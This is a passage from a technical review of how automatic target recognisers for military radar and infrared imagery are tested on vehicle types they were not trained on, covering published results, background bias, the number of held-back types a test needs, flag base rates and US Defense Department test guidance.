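| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles on an intermediate background | 61.2% | 88.4% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
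| Random noise | 21.3% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

With outlier exposure, held-back vehicles were the hardest to detect, as one would expect. With ordinary training, the order was reversed. The recogniser detected held-back vehicles fairly well, but it was usually more confident about random noise than about real tanks. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves it for later study. A test therefore has to cover the whole range of similarity to the training types, because good results on similar types do not guarantee good results on dissimilar ones.

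More training images helped only with the near types. Going from 1 to 25 images per type raised the AUROC for held-back vehicles by 28 percentage points but changed it by less than one point for simulated vehicles on grass. A builder who tests only against simulated vehicles might conclude that 25 images per type are no better than one.

### Eleven vehicles in infrared

Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) report the fullest recent infrared test in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*. They used a public US Army dataset, distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), with thermal images of 11 types of military and civilian vehicle. In the main experiment, they trained on seven military types and held back the T-72, the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun, a pickup and an SUV.

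Their method, SCOUR, leaves the classifier alone and adds a second network, trained on the same known types, that scores how well an image fits each type. The system multiplies the standardised score by the classifier's probability and applies a threshold. (Taken literally, the published formula has a fault. A standardised score is negative for about half of the known images, and multiplying it by a high probability can then push the right type below a wrong one. The reported accuracy suggests that the program does something else, but a builder should check this before copying the formula.)

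They compared SCOUR with three existing methods. "Good Classifier" is the baseline of Vaze and colleagues, which uses the confidence of a well-trained classifier. CAC pulls each type into a tight cluster, and ARPL+CS adds artificial examples to reciprocal points. In two further experiments, they trained on tracked vehicles and held back wheeled ones, then did the reverse. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by accuracy on known types.

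| Known types | Unseen types | SCOUR | Good Classifier | CAC | ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, SUV | 0.90; 83% | 0.80; 80% | 0.76; 82% | 0.56; 58% |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 0.79; 79% | 0.53; 78% | 0.67; 76% | 0.61; 28% |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 0.87; 70% | 0.80; 76% | 0.53; 80% | 0.45; 55% |

SCOUR had the highest AUROC in every split. The AUROC of Good Classifier depended heavily on the split, falling from 0.80 to 0.53 when the known types were tracked vehicles. A builder who tested only one split could therefore misjudge how well the confidence threshold works on others.

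In the last row, SCOUR named 70% of known vehicles correctly and Good Classifier named 76%, which weakens the case for SCOUR. Multiplying accuracy by AUROC, as a rough guide to the OSCR area, gives about 0.61 for both. In the first row, the same calculation gives 0.74 for SCOUR and 0.64 for Good Classifier. A larger network, ResNet-18, raised SCOUR's accuracy there by one percentage point but lowered its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82, so a better classifier is not always better at rejecting unseen types.

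The AUROC of 0.90 covers two civilian vehicles and two armoured ones. If each pair supplied half of the unseen images, it could be the average of 0.99 on the civilian vehicles and 0.81 on the armoured ones. Cuellar and colleagues do not report the two pairs separately, although the result on armoured vehicles matters more to a military user.

The same paper compares the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, with animals as the known classes and vehicles as the unseen ones. That comparison is unreliable because the accuracy and AUROC of all three existing methods have the same digits: 78.13% and 0.7813, 71.56% and 0.7156, 74.79% and 0.7479. Accuracy measures how well a method labels known images, whereas AUROC measures how well it separates known images from unseen ones, so the two should not normally match. Most likely, one column is a copy of the other. The infrared figures don't show this pattern,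 but the low accuracy of ARPL+CS suggests that it was poorly trained. It labelled 28% of images correctly, and guessing among the five tracked types would give 20%. SCOUR's lead over Good Classifier is therefore the fairest measure of its advantage.

### The ground behind the vehicle

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya measured how much a recogniser can learn from the ground alone. He trained and tested a modern network on MSTAR images with the central square blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, accuracy with the vehicle removed was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

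The ATRNet-STAR figure comes from a random split of the images into training and test sets. Shaya points out that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so a random split probably puts near-copies in both sets. When the test used new scenes, accuracy with the vehicle removed fell to 6.9%. Accuracy on complete images was 22.8%, and blanking out the ground raised it to 30.8%, so the ground had become a source of errors. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the ground even more. With the vehicle removed, its accuracy was 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR.

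Shaya did not test novelty scores, but a novelty score can also depend on the ground, and can flag a held-back type because of the ground alone. Suppose the toy network uses a second feature that describes the ground. It averages 0 where the trucks were imaged and 4 at another site, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. If we ignore tanks, a distance limit of 2.45 flags 5% of trucks at their original site. The same limit flags a held-back type 96% of the time if it matches trucks exactly in x but is imaged at the other site. It would flag that type only 5% of the time at the trucks' site, and would flag 96% of trucks imaged at the other site.

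Inkawhich's results contain a hint of this effect. The three simulated sets differ in their backgrounds, and detection was easiest on roads and hardest on grass. The gap between the two was 10 percentage points after outlier exposure and 16 with ordinary training. MSTAR's vehicles stood on grass, so the simulated roads were less familiar surroundings than the simulated grass, even though the vehicles on them were no stranger.

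Shaya recommends reporting accuracy on the background alone and on the vehicle alone, and both controls also suit novelty tests. A builder can train the recogniser on images with the vehicles blanked out and calculate the AUROC for held-back types. If the AUROC is 0.85 on these images and 0.88 on full images, the vehicles have contributed very little. In Shaya's experiments under familiar conditions, restricting the input to the vehicle reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.5% on MSTAR and from 90.8% to 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR.

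The same study found a related problem with viewing angle. Networks trained on images at one or more elevation angles were on average 57% accurate at an angle 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya then included images of 30 types at the test angle in the training data, while the other 10 types appeared only at an angle 45° away. Accuracy on those 10 was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate the appearance of targets at the test angle with the 30 types it was trained on there.

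Shaya describes these errors as confident but reports label counts without confidence scores, so a rejection test might still catch some of them. A simpler safeguard uses the collection angle, which the operator always knows. The system can compare this angle with those of the proposed type's training images and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A test should include some known types at angles where only other types have training images, because real libraries often have such gaps.

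### How many types a test needs

For the claim "this system catches unseen types", the sample size is the number of types, however many images there are of each. Suppose the builder decides in advance that the system catches a type if it withholds a known label from at least 80% of that type's images, and that it catches all five held-back types. If it would miss a share b of all the types it might meet, the chance of this result is (1 − b)⁵. Setting this to 0.05 gives

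b = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

With 95% confidence, the builder can say only that the system misses no more than 45% of types. To bring the limit down to 5%, the system has to catch n types without a miss, where

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

so the test needs 59 types. One miss raises the requirement to 93. If the system misses one type out of five, the limit is 66%.

| Held-back types, all caught | Example of a test this size | Upper limit on the share missed |
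|---|---|---|
| 2 | The confusers of Wang and colleagues | 78% |
| 3 | The fixed split of Xiao and colleagues | 63% |
| 4 | The main infrared test | 53% |
| 5 | | 45% |
| 10 | Every MSTAR vehicle type in turn | 26% |
| 40 | Every ATRNet-STAR type in turn | 7% |
| 59 | | 5% |

These limits apply only to a perfect result, which none of the experiments achieved. They also require the held-back types to be a random sample of the types the system will meet, but real test sets contain the vehicles that were available to borrow and image, and an adversary designs decoys to defeat the system. The calculation is therefore most useful for rejecting exaggerated claims. Setting separate limits for near types, civilian vehicles and decoys requires a sample of each, and few builders will have 59 examples of any of them.

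### How often a flag is right

Test sets usually contain far more unseen vehicles than a sensor would encounter in use. Nearly half of the images in the rejection test by Wang and colleagues showed confusers. Suppose a system catches 80% of unseen inputs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones. Of 10,000 inputs in the field, 2% show unseen types, so

correct flags = 0.80 × 200 = 160

false flags = 0.05 × 9,800 = 490

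share of flags that are right = 160 / 650 = 25%.

An analyst who checks the flags will find a known vehicle three times out of four. The system's error rates haven't changed, but the usefulness of a flag depends heavily on how common unseen types are.

| Share of inputs that are unseen | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 3% |

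AUROC and the false acceptance rate are the same in every row, so a buyer could not tell from either how the share of correct flags changes as unseen types become rarer. When unseen types make up 2% of inputs, reducing false flags helps more than catching more unseen types. Catching all of them would raise the share of correct flags only to 29%. Cutting the false flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 55%, even if the stricter threshold caught only 60% of unseen inputs.

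Engineers have long known about this problem. According to Sandia slides on an obsolete radar recogniser, it could not calculate its confidence correctly without the ratio of targets to confusers. Zelnio, Ross and Bryant found that the confuser and likelihood models described earlier cut the typical error in the recogniser's estimate of the probability of a target from 0.27 to 0.09, but that result applies to the mix of vehicles in their test. A test report should give the two error rates separately so that users can repeat the calculation with the mix they expect.

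### Official guidance

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures and responsibilities for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. According to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, manuals state what is required, and guidebooks give practitioners the detail on how to do it.

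The manual takes part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, which contains the requirement most relevant to unfamiliar inputs. The 2023 edition requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. It also requires a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended. Decoys and deceptive paint are practicable countermeasures, so tests of any recogniser that supports such a weapon should include them. Withholding a label is one way for the recogniser to trigger the request for operator input.

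A contract can make this a measurable requirement. It might allow the system to flag at most 5% of known vehicles at a site not used in training, and to give a known label to at most 20% of the images of any held-back type. The evaluator should choose the held-back types and keep their images, and the builder should deliver the system's thresholds before the test begins.
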